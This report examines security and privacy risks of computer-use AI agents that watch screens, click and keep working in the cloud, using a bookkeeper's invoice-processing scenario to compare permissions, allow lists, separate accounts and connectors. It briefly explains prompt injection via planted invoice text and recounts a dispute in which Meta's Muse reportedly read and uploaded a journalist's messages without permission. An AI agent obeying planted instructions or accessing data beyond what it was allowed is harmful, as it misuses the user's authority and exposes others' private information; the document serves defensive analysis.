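# AI agents that watch and control a user's screen and keep working in the cloud: security risks and supervision

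## How an agent that watches and controls a screen works

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and leaves the user to act on it, the agent opens programs, fills in forms and presses buttons itself. It also differs from ordinary office automation, in which a programmer links two systems through an interface made for the purpose, or records a macro that repeats clicks at fixed positions and breaks when a button moves. The agent can try to use any software that a person can use by looking at the screen.

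Anthropic introduced the idea to a wide public in October 2024 with a beta feature called "computer use". Furze (2026), in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, recalls it as a research tool that ran only inside a virtual computer, with a limited browser and a few applications such as LibreOffice. OpenAI released Operator in January 2025, and Zapier describes both products as the same combination of language model, screenshots and virtual machine.

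Makers have since given some agents the ability to learn a task by watching a user do it. Some agents are now also persistent, meaning they keep working between conversations and while the user is away. Persistent agents usually run on a cloud machine, a computer in a provider's data centre that is separate from the user's laptop.

### A bookkeeper's invoices

A bookkeeper at a small company might handle thirty invoices on a busy day, which suppliers email to a shared mailbox, mostly as PDF attachments. For each one, she opens the attachment, switches to the accounting site in another browser tab, finds the supplier, enters the invoice number, date, amount and due date, picks an expense category and saves. When an invoice falls due, she opens the payment screen, checks the supplier's bank details and the amount, and submits the payment.

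The risks differ a good deal between the places she visits. Anyone can send a message to the mailbox. A wrong entry in the company's records on the accounting site is a nuisance, but someone can usually correct it. Money sent to the wrong account from the payment screen may not be recoverable.

Now she gives the work to an agent. It watches her process a few invoices during the day and builds a learned routine, a procedure it can repeat on its own. She goes home at six with the laptop in her bag. At two in the morning, the agent starts up on a cloud machine, opens the mailbox, enters the new invoices, prepares the payments due and leaves a summary for the morning.

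When a familiar supplier's bank details change, she phones the supplier to check. An agent that had only watched her screen would miss the call and see a four-minute pause, followed by a click on "Save".

### One turn of the cycle

In every product, the agent works in a loop. Suppose it has an invoice for £1,240 open and has reached the accounting site's form for a new bill.

1. Software on the machine captures the screen, as an image, as a list of the controls on it, or both.
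2. The capture goes to the AI model together with the task and a record of the steps so far. The model interprets it: this is the new-bill form, the supplier is filled in, the amount is still empty.
3. The model chooses an action and writes it out in a form that a program can execute, such as a click at a certain point followed by the keystrokes "1240.00".
4. A program outside the model sends that click and those keystrokes to the browser or operating system, which treats them much as it would treat input from a real mouse and keyboard.
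5. The software captures the screen again. Perhaps the amount is now in its field. Perhaps a warning about a duplicate invoice number has appeared, and the next turn has to deal with that.

The model operates the screen through other software. In OpenAI's example code for developers, the client sends short pieces of code to a separate environment, which runs them with PyAutoGUI, a library that moves the pointer and presses keys, or Playwright, a library that drives a browser. Text or images come back with the original request's identifier, so the model can match each result to the action that caused it. In a related guide, OpenAI calls the intermediary a "driver", meaning code that reads the environment or performs an allowed action. The developer's application remains responsible for the session, permissions and cleanup.

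This division matters for safety because the program around the model can enforce firm limits. If that program has no permission to press "Submit payment", it will not press the button, whatever the model outputs.

The loop also has two built-in weaknesses. The first is the delay between capture and click, during which a pop-up may appear and receive the click instead. The second, more serious weakness is that the model receives the user's instructions and the contents of the screen together, and has to work out which parts are instructions to follow and which are only material to read. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider exploits this by planting text or images in what the agent reads so that it follows the outsider's instructions. In the bookkeeper's case, an invoice is the obvious place to plant them.

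### Screenshots and the accessibility tree

A screenshot captures anything that software displays, including a scanned invoice, a chart or a forty-year-old stock program in a terminal window. Because the screenshot is only a picture, the model has to read figures from the pixels, as a person does, and estimate where buttons are. Small type and crowded tables make misreadings more likely, and a click a few pixels off can hit the neighbouring row.

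The accessibility tree is the list of controls that applications expose to screen readers, the programs that read a display aloud to blind users. Each entry typically gives a control's role, name, current value and state. For example, one entry might describe an empty text field named "Amount" and another an enabled button named "Save". An agent can read exact text from the tree and address a button by name wherever it sits in the window. However, this depends on the application's developers labelling their controls. If they did not, the tree lists controls without names, and a scanned invoice may appear in it as a single unlabelled image.

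The two can also differ in what they include. A tree may contain text that has scrolled out of view or that the page's designer hid from sighted users, so an agent reading the tree can take in words that the bookkeeper doesn't see on the same page.

Products use screenshots, the tree or both. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, the successor to Operator, uses screenshots of a virtual browser window to "see" pages, fill out forms and click. A newer Mac feature, Appshots, attaches a screenshot of the frontmost window to a chat, along with any text the application makes available, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. Using both makes sense for the invoice work, because the agent can use the tree to find the named fields on the accounting site and the image to read the supplier's scan.

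On a Mac, neither route is available by default. The user must first give the agent a grant, which is a permission, such as screen recording or input control, that the user or the operating system gives. OpenAI's desktop feature needs two grants, which macOS labels Screen Recording and Accessibility.

### Where each part runs

While the agent works on the bookkeeper's laptop, it captures the screen and clicks inside her own browser, under her own logins. Models of this class run on the provider's servers, so on each turn of the loop the laptop sends out a picture or description of the accounting site for the model to interpret and receives an instruction to click.

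At night the laptop is no longer involved, and the browser runs on the cloud machine. That machine captures the screen and clicks, while the model runs where it did before. One company may own both the machine and the model, but OpenAI lists several outside firms, including Browserbase and Daytona, that rent out browsers or desktops for agents to operate. If the machine is rented from such a firm, the invoice passes through the mail provider, the rented machine and the model provider before it reaches the accounting site.

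A session is a logged-in state with a website or application that lasts until it expires or someone ends it. The bookkeeper's sessions are in the browser on her laptop and do not move with the agent to the data centre, so the cloud machine needs its own. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), one of OpenAI's agents stays signed in to a site after a single approved sign-in until the session expires. xAI's agent, Grok Bot, also keeps sign-ins, browser sessions and files between tasks, and it continues working while the user's laptop is closed, according to xAI's *Use the computer and apps*.

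### Observing, acting and persisting

These agents combine three abilities, which are easier to understand separately because each can exist without the others and fails in its own way. Sellers tend to present the combination as a single tireless assistant that knows how its user works.

Observing here means watching the user's own screen while the user works. Every computer-use agent looks at the screen it operates, but that may be a blank browser in a data centre, which shows nothing of what the user is doing. Acting means sending clicks and keystrokes, or doing the equivalent through a connected app. Persisting means continuing to work when nobody is present.

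An Appshot only observes. Anthropic's 2024 tool acted, but only inside its sandbox. An agent that sorts email overnight through a direct connection to the mailbox persists without seeing a screen. A failure in observation leaks information, while a failure in action changes a record or moves money. Persistence does no harm by itself, but it means that the person who might have noticed either failure in time to stop it is no longer watching.

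A learned routine connects watching the screen to acting on it, and since the summer of 2026 users have been able to create one by demonstrating a task. Anthropic's version reached Pro, Max and Team subscribers on July 21, according to *Forget prompts* (Sood, 2026). Sood's first suggested use is organising invoices in a spreadsheet. Anthropic's *How to create custom skills* describes the steps. The user presses record on a Mac and does the task, for about ten minutes at most, explaining it aloud if they wish. Claude, Anthropic's model, receives a video of the screen with the clicks, typing and voice. It then proposes a "skill", which the user can read before saving or dismissing it.

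OpenAI sells a close equivalent inside Codex, its agent app for coding and other computer work. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* lists filing an expense as an example of a task to record. After the recording, Codex drafts a skill that covers when to use the workflow, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to verify the result. For the next run, the user supplies only what has changed, such as a new file or date range.

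In both products the result is a set of written instructions, which is the main difference from a macro. A macro replays the clicks, while the agent reads the instructions and repeats the whole cycle, capturing and interpreting the screen at every step. The routine therefore still works after the accounting site is redesigned. It can also run on a different machine, or through a direct connection to the accounting software with no screen involved. For the same reason, the clicks may differ from one run to the next.

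Anthropic and OpenAI both suggest ways to supply what a demonstration leaves out. Anthropic recommends narration because it can explain what the screen alone cannot, such as why the user skips a step. OpenAI advises adding "hidden preferences" afterwards, such as naming conventions and decision points. The bookkeeper's phone call to the supplier is one of these decision points, and the routine will include it only if she thinks to mention it. She may not, because people are not good at listing what they do without thinking.

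### The products in December 2026

Three large companies launched persistent agents for consumers within about six weeks. Meta released Muse in the United States on September 8. OpenAI presented its agents, called dots, on September 29 in *Introducing dots*. Anthropic's Claude Duet followed on October 21, according to the dates in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*.

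Muse, dots and Duet are not equally easy to get. Most uses of Muse are free. Dots began with the more expensive Pro and Business Premium plans. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the feature needed a lot of computing power and that a limited rollout would show how people used it. On December 2 the company opened dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide. Dots are now also available in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, and are on by default for Enterprise customers. Duet is still a research preview with a waiting list for paying subscribers in the United States, according to CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know*.

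The fourth, Instinct, comes from a start-up about a year old. It has no app. Users text, phone or email it, and it has its own phone number, email address and cloud computer, according to 虎嗅网's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business site's article built around an interview with the founder, Noah Shinn. In late September, when investors valued the company at $10 billion, new users still needed an invitation. The article reports that the number of users was recently growing by 10 to 11% a day, a rate that would double it roughly every week and cannot last long. It also reports that transactions through the service were running at more than $1 billion a year, about half of it for travel.

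| Product | Observes the user's own screen | Acts | Persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's dots | While working on the user's laptop, with permission | On its own cloud computer, in connected apps, on the laptop with permission | Yes, in the cloud |
| Meta's Muse | No known feature | On its own cloud computer | Yes, in the cloud |
| Anthropic's Claude Duet | No known feature, but it has the user's skills from the Claude app | Through connectors and plugins | Yes |
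| Instinct | No known feature | On its own cloud computer, by phone and by email | Yes, in the cloud |
| OpenAI's Codex with Record & Replay | While the user records | On the Mac, in a browser, through plugins | On the Mac, even when locked |

Dots have the widest reach of the four persistent agents. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that each dot works from its own cloud computer, which the user can open at any time to see what the dot is doing. Riley also reports that dots can reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins and, with permission, work directly on their owner's laptop. Dots therefore combine all three abilities. Riley describes them as learning preferences from feedback. Learning a task from a recorded demonstration is a Codex feature, and OpenAI's instructions for it do not mention dots. Computer History is an optional Mac feature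 that lets ChatGPT recall earlier work from apps and websites the user has selected, but OpenAI's guide does not cover whether dots can use it.

Codex offers something close to the bookkeeper's arrangement. She can record the invoice routine on her Mac and have Codex replay it there, and since May 2026 the Mac can be locked while Codex works, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026). Codex then observes, acts and persists on one computer, without a cloud machine. However, the laptop has to stay switched on, so she can't put it away in her bag. Record & Replay was also initially unavailable in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland, so a bookkeeper in Leeds could have a dot before she could record a routine for Codex.

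Anthropic may have the most direct path from the recording to the nightly run. A skill saved from a recording works "like any other skill", and Anthropic's *Claude Duet* promises that the user's memory, skills and apps from the Claude app are there from the first message. Together, these statements imply that an agent working while the user is away could use a routine recorded earlier in the Claude app. This is an inference, and Anthropic does not advertise the combination. It is also unclear whether Duet would click through the accounting site as the bookkeeper did. The product page lists QuickBooks, a widely used accounting program, among its connectors, so Duet might do the same work without a screen.

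None of the five is sold as a system that watches invoices during the day and processes them in the cloud overnight, although all the parts are on the market. At least one maker, OpenAI, has a direct interest in this job. It is previewing "specialist" dots, which employers set up for a single task, giving each dot its own identity and credentials. Riley lists invoice processing among the jobs OpenAI tried out internally.

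### How well the agents work

Furze, who used the autumn's new models for everyday tasks while writing the article, judged computer use solved "for the most part", but agents still score well below 100% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of tasks on a computer desktop. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots at their launch, scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

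The two verdicts are compatible. A task that takes an agent 40 minutes is much longer than entering one invoice, so the failure rate should be far lower for the invoice. But the bookkeeper's agent enters thirty invoices a night. If it gets 99% of them right and its errors are independent, the chance of a night without a mistake is 0.99^30, or about 74%, so roughly one night in four has at least one error. At 99.9% accuracy, it is about one night in 34. During the day, she would see a wrong figure appear in the form and could correct it before saving, but at two in the morning the agent saves it and goes on to the next invoice.

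## What permission to see and control a screen grants

The agent needs two permissions on the bookkeeper's Mac, screen recording and control of the computer. Both are switches in the system settings, and neither is labeled as giving access to invoices or money. But with both on, the agent can pay a supplier, because her browser is logged in to the accounting site and the agent can click the payment button.

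Authority is broader than permission. It covers everything the agent can bring about with its grants and logins, whether or not anyone intended it. Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023) make a similar distinction, using "permissions" for direct access rights and treating authority separately. The two can change at different times. If the bookkeeper logs in to the company's bank on Tuesday and leaves the tab open, the agent's authority grows that day, even though she hasn't changed any settings since installing it. The settings list only the agent's grants, so she can't see its full authority there.

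### The switches on a Mac and on Windows

The user turns screen recording on or off for each app. According to Apple's *Control access to screen and system audio recording on Mac*, the user can let an app record both the screen and audio or only the audio, and the app maker's terms govern the data it collects. The permission can't be limited to a single window. macOS has a separate panel for choosing one window to share, but an app with full permission bypasses it. A prompt in the 2024 version of macOS described this as a request to "bypass the system private window picker", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *macOS Sequoia just made screen recording a lot easier*.

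Screen-recording permission alone lets an agent watch but not click. Remote-support software, which lets a technician take over a customer's computer, needs the same permissions as an agent. According to N-able's *Take Control security requirements for macOS*, the technician can take control only if the accessibility setting is on, and can otherwise only observe.

That setting serves screen readers, voice control and similar aids, which must be able to press any button in any program. An agent needs the same ability, so it asks for the same setting. Apple's *Allow accessibility apps to access your Mac* warns that the setting also gives access to contacts, calendar and other information. In macOS 27.2 it is called Device Control and Data Access. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) relays Apple's description of what it allows, including sending email,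 monitoring the keyboard, recording the screen and controlling any app.

macOS has two related permissions. Automation, which Apple describes in *Allow apps to control other apps on Mac*, lets one app use another's features without the user opening the second app. Full Disk Access lets an app read files that macOS otherwise protects, including mail and messages.

Full Disk Access caused a public dispute this autumn, when the journalist Jason Aten wrote that Meta's Muse had read and uploaded Aten's messages without permission. Meta answered that Muse can do this only with Full Disk Access and a Messages connector turned on in Muse's own settings. Aten replied that the connector was on despite a clear refusal. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) finds the circumstances unclear, and they may stay that way. macOS enforces the Full Disk Access requirement, but Meta's software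 enforces the connector setting, so a user who has granted Full Disk Access depends on Meta's software alone to keep the agent out of the messages.

None of these switches limits which websites the agent opens, which buttons it presses or how much it spends, and none requires anyone to be at the desk while it works.

Windows has traditionally had no such pair of switches for ordinary desktop programs. A program the user runs can capture the screen and send clicks and keystrokes to other programs without a prompt, unless those programs run with administrator rights. In effect, the user grants both permissions by installing the software. For agents, however, Microsoft has begun to build a separate account on the same computer.

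### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The usual standard for judging a grant of permission is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage, since a program that goes wrong can misuse only the privileges it has. They also pointed out that if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check.

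The Mac's control switch makes this rule hard for even an honest developer to follow. Maccy, a small clipboard manager, only needs to press Command-V for the user. But macOS offers no narrower permission, so Maccy's developer, quoted in *System & App Protection Override* (Tsai, 2026), has to ask for the same one as a program built to control the whole computer. The invoice agent likewise needs only a few fields and buttons on one site, but the switch covers every program on the machine.

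Least privilege concerns how much a program can do. A separate problem, the confused deputy, occurs when a program misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes this problem through a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler, which translated source code into a form the machine could run, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory. The operating system gave it permission to write there. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

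Hardy insists that the code that wrote the output was correct. The problem was that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its own licence and the customer's request, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. A tighter licence would have helped only in part. If the licence had covered only the statistics file, the billing records would have survived, but a customer could still have overwritten the statistics file by naming it as the output file.

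Hardy's remedy is a capability, a token that identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The customer gives the compiler a token for the file that should receive the debugging output, and the compiler uses its own token for the statistics. A customer who has no token for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it.

The invoice agent is a deputy in much the same position. The bookkeeper provides the authority to pay, and the supplier's invoice provides the account number. If a fraudster sends a convincing invoice with a false account number, the agent may use her authority to pay the fraudster, even without prompt injection. A remedy based on Hardy's ideas would let the agent choose only among supplier records whose bank details the bookkeeper has entered herself, so it could not take an account number from an invoice.

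### From a screen grant to everything the user can do

The case against general screen control rests on three premises:

1. The agent works inside the user's sessions.
2. Websites and applications often cannot tell its clicks from the user's.
3. The grant sets no limits of its own on applications, sites or buttons.

If all three hold, a general screen grant conveys nearly everything the user can do at that computer.

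An agent running on the user's laptop usually works inside the user's sessions, while an agent with its own browser in the cloud does not, at least until somebody logs that browser in. The security firm Pluto Security examined Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, and found that it handles files and commands inside a virtual machine with strict network limits, where it can open only the folders the user has approved. However, Cowork clicks on the real desktop and browses through the user's own Chrome, with the user's cookies and sessions. The browser extension puts the agent's tabs in a separate group, which makes them easier to watch, but the group shares its cookies with all the other tabs. Pluto notes that Anthropic discloses this design.

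A website often cannot tell an agent's clicks from the user's, because it normally recognises a visitor by the session. When the browser submits the new-bill form, the request carries the bookkeeper's session cookie whether she or the agent pressed "Save". Some sites look for signs of automation, such as odd timing or pointer movement. But an accounting site that detected an agent would still need a rule about what agents may do, and a site built for people may have none. The operating system is better placed to tell the clicks apart, because it delivers the artificial ones. The test version of macOS 27.3 shows an indicator in the menu bar when one app controls another through the new control permission, but this does not change the request that the accounting site receives.

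The third premise was fairly accurate for the Mac until this autumn. It is the easiest of the three to change, because operating-system makers can add limits without needing every website to cooperate.

Even if all three premises hold, "nearly" allows for some important exceptions. The agent can't get past a bank's request for confirmation on the bookkeeper's phone, or a locked password manager. But if her phone's text messages also appear on the Mac, the agent can read a code sent by text. Many sites also email password-reset links, so an agent that controls her mailbox can get into accounts she wasn't logged in to. The conclusion is roughly right about what the agent can reach on a typical work laptop, but the argument doesn't establish how often the agent would go somewhere it shouldn't.

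### Allow lists for applications and sites

Alpert (2025), in *I don't want AI agents controlling my laptop*, wanted to give an agent access to everything except the bank, the password manager and a few files of credentials, but no desktop system offered that setting. Saltzer and Schroeder argued for the opposite approach, in which a system refuses access by default and lists what it permits, because an omission from that list blocks access and is likely to be noticed. If the bookkeeper forgets to allow the accounting site, the agent stops and she notices the next morning, but nothing alerts her if she forgets to block the payroll site.

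Apple is moving towards this kind of allowlist. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*, reports that the second beta of macOS 27.3, in November, split the control switch in two. One part, still called Accessibility, is for assistive technology, and the other, System & App Protection Override, is for everything else that controls the Mac. With the second, the user can choose which apps a program may control. Chance Miller of 9to5Mac, whom Hackett quotes, gives the example of allowing Mail but not Messages. The user can also make the program ask each time.

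A user can still give an agent access to the whole machine, after a series of warnings. Apple's list of the consequences, which Tsai reproduces, includes reading and deleting all the user's data. It also includes an item called "Browse As You on Websites", which is close to the first premise.

The new allow list meaningfully limits an agent that works in separate Mac programs, but it can't separate the bookkeeper's mail, accounts and bank, which are all tabs in one browser. The list treats the browser as a single app, so allowing it gives the agent access to every site where she is logged in. Apps also give access to one another's data. Tsai reads the new settings to mean that full control doesn't include Full Disk Access, but that a program can still get some of the same data by controlling other apps.

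Only the browser can restrict an agent to certain websites. Alpert thinks this could work, because browsers already keep each site's cookies separate, but it would need a maker that controls the browser. Some suppliers email a link to a download page instead of attaching the invoice, and an agent restricted to mail and accounting sites would have to leave those invoices for the morning.

Allow lists also take effort to set up and maintain. According to Tsai, the developer Wojciech Kulik counted nine clicks to give an app the new control permission and found the warnings misleading. John Gruber, who writes about Apple, complained that the menu-bar indicator is on so often that he would be more likely to miss an app misbehaving. Requiring the agent to ask every time doesn't work overnight, because the bookkeeper is asleep and can't answer.

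Some of these faults may be temporary, because macOS 27.3 was still in beta on December 4. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) objected that an app could neither request particular folders nor find out which ones it could access. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) reports that a later beta added a permission called Private Folders, which lets apps request specific sensitive folders. But Apple is leaving existing permissions in force, so an agent that the bookkeeper set up in October keeps its broad permission after the update unless she changes it.

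### A separate account for the agent

A different approach is to give the agent its own account. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced that agents would get standard accounts, so that Windows could set their permissions separately from the user's. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the resulting agent workspace, which was in preview for testers in December 2025. The agent works on its own desktop in a separate Windows session while the user keeps working in hers, and it has only a limited view of what she is doing.

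This arrangement counters the first premise because the agent does not start inside her sessions. It also helps with the second, at least on the computer itself, because one of Microsoft's stated aims is that anyone can distinguish an agent's actions from the user's.

This isolation has large exceptions, however. Once the user consents, the agent can read and write in six of the user's folders, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop, where a bookkeeper is likely to keep payroll files. A single setting covers all six folders together. By default, the agent can also use any application installed for all users of the computer. Only an administrator can turn the feature on, but it is then on for everyone who uses the computer.

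Giving the agent a separate account removes the access that made the laptop convenient. The agent cannot use the accounting site until someone signs it in. If the bookkeeper uses her own password, the site again attributes the agent's actions to her, and the agent can do anything there that she can, though it can no longer reach the rest of her desktop. It would be better to create a second user with fewer rights on the accounting site, if the site allows it. Alpert expects companies to give agents their own credentials for this reason. The agent also cannot learn by watching her desktop from a separate account, so she would have to record the demonstration in her own account and give the agent the resulting routine.

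### Connectors limited to named functions

A connector links an agent to an application and offers a fixed list of functions, such as "create bill" or "find supplier". The agent supplies the values and the connector carries out the function, without using the screen. If the list has no payment function, the agent cannot pay through the connector, even if it misreads an invoice. Of the three remedies, connectors come closest to least privilege because they limit individual actions rather than whole programs.

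Replacing the mouse with a connector, which lets an agent call software interfaces directly, does not by itself make the agent safer. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on these systems, compares clicks with such calls. Calls are often easier to log, but a single call can do more than a single click. A "run any command" function gives an agent more direct power than a mouse does. An "update supplier" function looks harmless, but the record it changes includes the supplier's bank details. The risk depends on which functions the connector offers, so someone at the company has to read the list and check what each one allows the agent to do.

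The agent loses the most usefulness here, because some programs will never have a connector and existing connectors can do only what their developers foresaw. The agent may be able to enter a bill but not merge two records for the same supplier, so the bookkeeper has to handle unusual cases herself. She also gains little from adding the connector if she leaves the general screen grant on, because the agent can still open the accounting site and press the payment button.

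### The invoice agent under three grants

Suppose the payment screen is part of the accounting site, as in many such products, and the bookkeeper has also left a bank tab open. The first grant lets the agent control her whole desktop. The second limits it to her mail and the accounting site, and the browser enforces that limit. The third gives it a connector that can enter bills for existing suppliers but cannot pay bills or edit supplier records, and a mail rule forwards the invoice attachments to the agent.

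| Grant | What a wrong action could reach | What stays out of reach | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole desktop | Payments, supplier bank details and all bills; all her mail; the bank and every other site with a live session; files and messages on the Mac | Steps that need her phone or a password the agent cannot get | Very little |
| Mail and accounting only | Payments, supplier bank details and all bills; all her mail, including sending and deleting | The bank's site, other sites, files and messages | Fetch invoices from suppliers' download pages; use a spreadsheet |
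| Connector that enters bills | Wrong, duplicate or missing bills | Payments, supplier bank details, the mailbox and everything else on the Mac | Pay, add a supplier, tidy up records, answer a query by email |

If the agent drops the decimal point in the £1,240 invoice, it enters "1240.00" as £124,000. With control of the whole desktop, it then saves the bill, finds it due and submits the payment. It does the same if she limits it to mail and accounting, because the payment screen is inside the site she allowed. The narrower grant doesn't protect her from a bad payment, but it does protect her from other errors, such as a stray click in the bank tab or a deleted payroll file.

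With the connector, the £124,000 bill stays unpaid in the accounts until she arrives. She will probably notice that it is a hundred times too large, but she might miss a smaller error, such as £1,420 in place of £1,240. If she then approves the morning's payments without comparing them with the invoices, the wrong amount still goes out.

The grants differ more in what they let the agent do with the false account number. Under either of the first two, the agent can copy the number from the invoice into the supplier's record and then pay that account. The connector doesn't let the agent enter the number anywhere. The bill goes to the existing supplier record, which still has the bank details the bookkeeper checked by phone. But with the connector, she has to make the payments herself, and a bill that falls due overnight waits until she is back at her desk.

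## What continuous screen observation exposes

Restricting the agent to a connector stops it from paying anyone, but the bookkeeper still has to teach it the job. If she teaches it through screen observation, the repeated capture of what a screen shows, it sees everything on her screen at the time, including anything unrelated to the job.

Suppose she has the £1,240 invoice open beside the accounting site when a banner appears with a message from a colleague, Priya: "Back in hospital Thursday. Please don't tell the others yet." The software captures the screen before the banner disappears. That one image contains the supplier's bank details, part of the company's accounts, the titles of her other browser tabs and Priya's message.

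### One image from capture to deletion

The image can pass through seven steps, although some products skip the filter, the storage on the laptop or the training.

| Step | What happens to the 11:42 image | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Software on the laptop copies the screen | The bookkeeper, and any other program that can record the screen at that moment |
| Filtering | Software leaves out certain apps or masks items it recognises as sensitive | Nobody new if this happens on the laptop; the provider, unmasked, if it happens on a server |
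| Storage | The laptop keeps the image or the text extracted from it | Anyone who can use her account on the laptop, including malware; possibly a backup service |
| Transmission | The laptop sends the image to the model | The provider's systems, and in principle any firm whose machines the provider rents |
| Retention | The provider keeps the image with the conversation, or a memory drawn from it | Anyone who gets into her agent account; provider staff with access |
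| Training | The provider adds some of the content to its training data | Staff who prepare the data; in rare cases, strangers to whom a model repeats it |
| Deletion | The laptop and the provider remove their copies, often at different times | Whoever still has a copy |

Where a filter runs matters as much as how well it works. Atlas, a browser that OpenAI has since retired, filtered data on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy*, if users opted in to "browser memories", those servers summarised the pages they visited, with filters designed to keep out bank account numbers, passwords, medical records and similar data. OpenAI deleted the page contents straight after summarising them and the filtered summaries within seven days. However, it still received the pages before filtering them, and the memories it drew from the summaries could outlast both.

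The provider has to be able to read the image because the model interprets it on the provider's own servers. Encrypting the connection protects the image from a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network, but not from the provider. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* allows the company to monitor any content that users submit, to prevent fraud and misuse. At that volume, most of the monitoring has to be automatic rather than done by employees looking through screenshots of invoices, but the policy is broad enough to cover Priya's message.

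Deletion is harder to verify than the other steps, because by then a file on the laptop, a conversation, a memory and a learned routine may all draw on the same image. Retention periods can also differ by product. TechCrunch reported in early 2025 that OpenAI might keep Operator's screenshots for up to 90 days after a user deleted them, compared with 30 days for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Later that year a US court ordered the company to preserve deleted conversations as evidence in a copyright case, and the order remained in force for several months. If a model has already been trained on the content, deleting the conversation does not remove the content's influence on that model.

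### Memory and training settings for dots and Muse

When the bookkeeper's agent works at night, the first three steps take place on OpenAI's computers, where a dot's browser runs, instead of on her laptop. Every capture is therefore made on the provider's computers, and no filter on the laptop can act on it.

Whether OpenAI trains on the work depends first on the kind of account. On personal plans, OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI's help page on connected apps gives the opposite default for Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces. Training is therefore on by default if the bookkeeper pays for Plus herself and uses it for the company's invoices, but off by default if her employer buys a Business workspace. The personal setting is called "Improve the model for everyone". Xcelcor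 tells dot owners to check their training setting before they approve a login.

That setting covers "eligible" conversation content, and some connected apps have extra restrictions that keep their information out. OpenAI also lets some sensitive sources block new memories. These limits favour the user, but they mean she can't tell from the setting alone which parts of a night's work OpenAI will use.

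Agent memory, which is information the agent stores from earlier work to use later, has separate controls. OpenAI's memory FAQ says users can view a summary and correct or delete a saved memory. The option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up. Another option deletes everything shown in the summary and turns memory off, but leaves past chats in place. To delete Priya's message, the bookkeeper would have to delete the memory and also find and delete the chat it came from.

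ChatGPT can also list the sources it used for an answer, such as a past chat or a connected email. This helps her find a stray memory, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. Priya's absence from it therefore doesn't prove that the message is gone.

Meta collects data through accounts because Muse has no known feature for watching the user's own screen. Gear Live's *Meta's Muse Wants Your Inbox, Your Calendar, and a Card on File* (2026) lists the inbox, the calendar, smart-home accounts and a payment card among the things a user must hand over to use Muse as Meta intends. ClawBeat's *Meta's Muse Is Better at Surveilling Than Helping Me* (2026), a machine-written summary of WIRED's critical September review, reports extensive data collection, constant prompts for more personal information and model training that is on by default. Muse keeps long-term preferences and commitments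 in a "Memory" document, which the user can edit but, unlike in ChatGPT, can't switch off completely.

Muse users can narrow the agent's access. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), they can grant read and write permission separately and limit either one to a particular task, service or period. Read permission matters most for exposure. Blocking the agent from sending email prevents embarrassing replies, but if it can read the whole mailbox, Meta still receives the mail.

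People hand over the data because it makes the agent useful. In TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, Lance Ulanoff describes letting Muse search the inbox, find an important missed message, help draft a reply and send it. Ulanoff also describes Muse as "always running", but an agent can run all day without continuously watching a screen, and continuous watching collects far more data.

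### A ten-minute recording and an all-day record

Observation during a task has a beginning and an end. A bookkeeper who records herself entering an invoice can close her other tabs and silence her messages before she starts. Because the recording is meant to show only invoice entry, she can also review it afterwards and spot anything that doesn't belong.

The agent watches the screen constantly to learn a user's habits, but nobody knows beforehand which habits will prove useful. A message to a colleague could be irrelevant, or it could be how she checks a supplier's new bank details. This uncertainty is a reason to have the agent keep nearly everything it records. It may also find patterns that no single image shows, such as how long her breaks are, or that she has started to look at job advertisements on Friday afternoons.

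Continuous observation also collects far more images than a short demonstration. At one capture every five seconds, a ten-minute demonstration produces 120 images, an eight-hour day produces 5,760, and a year of 220 working days produces 1,267,200. Captures at this rate have an 80% chance of catching a message banner that stays up for four seconds, so a year's archive would contain most of the messages that appeared on the user's screen.

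She could check 120 images, but checking 5,760 would take her 96 minutes every day, even at one second each, so only software can check that many.

OpenAI's Computer History falls in between. It covers only the apps and websites the user selects, and therefore only parts of the day, but a selected messaging app or mailbox still includes other people's messages.

### Contextual integrity and the colleague's message

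Defining privacy as secrecy or as the user's consent doesn't explain why Priya would be right to object. She gave up secrecy when she chose to send her news to one person. The bookkeeper, as the user, consented by choosing to record her own screen on a computer she was allowed to use, and she may have read all of the provider's terms.

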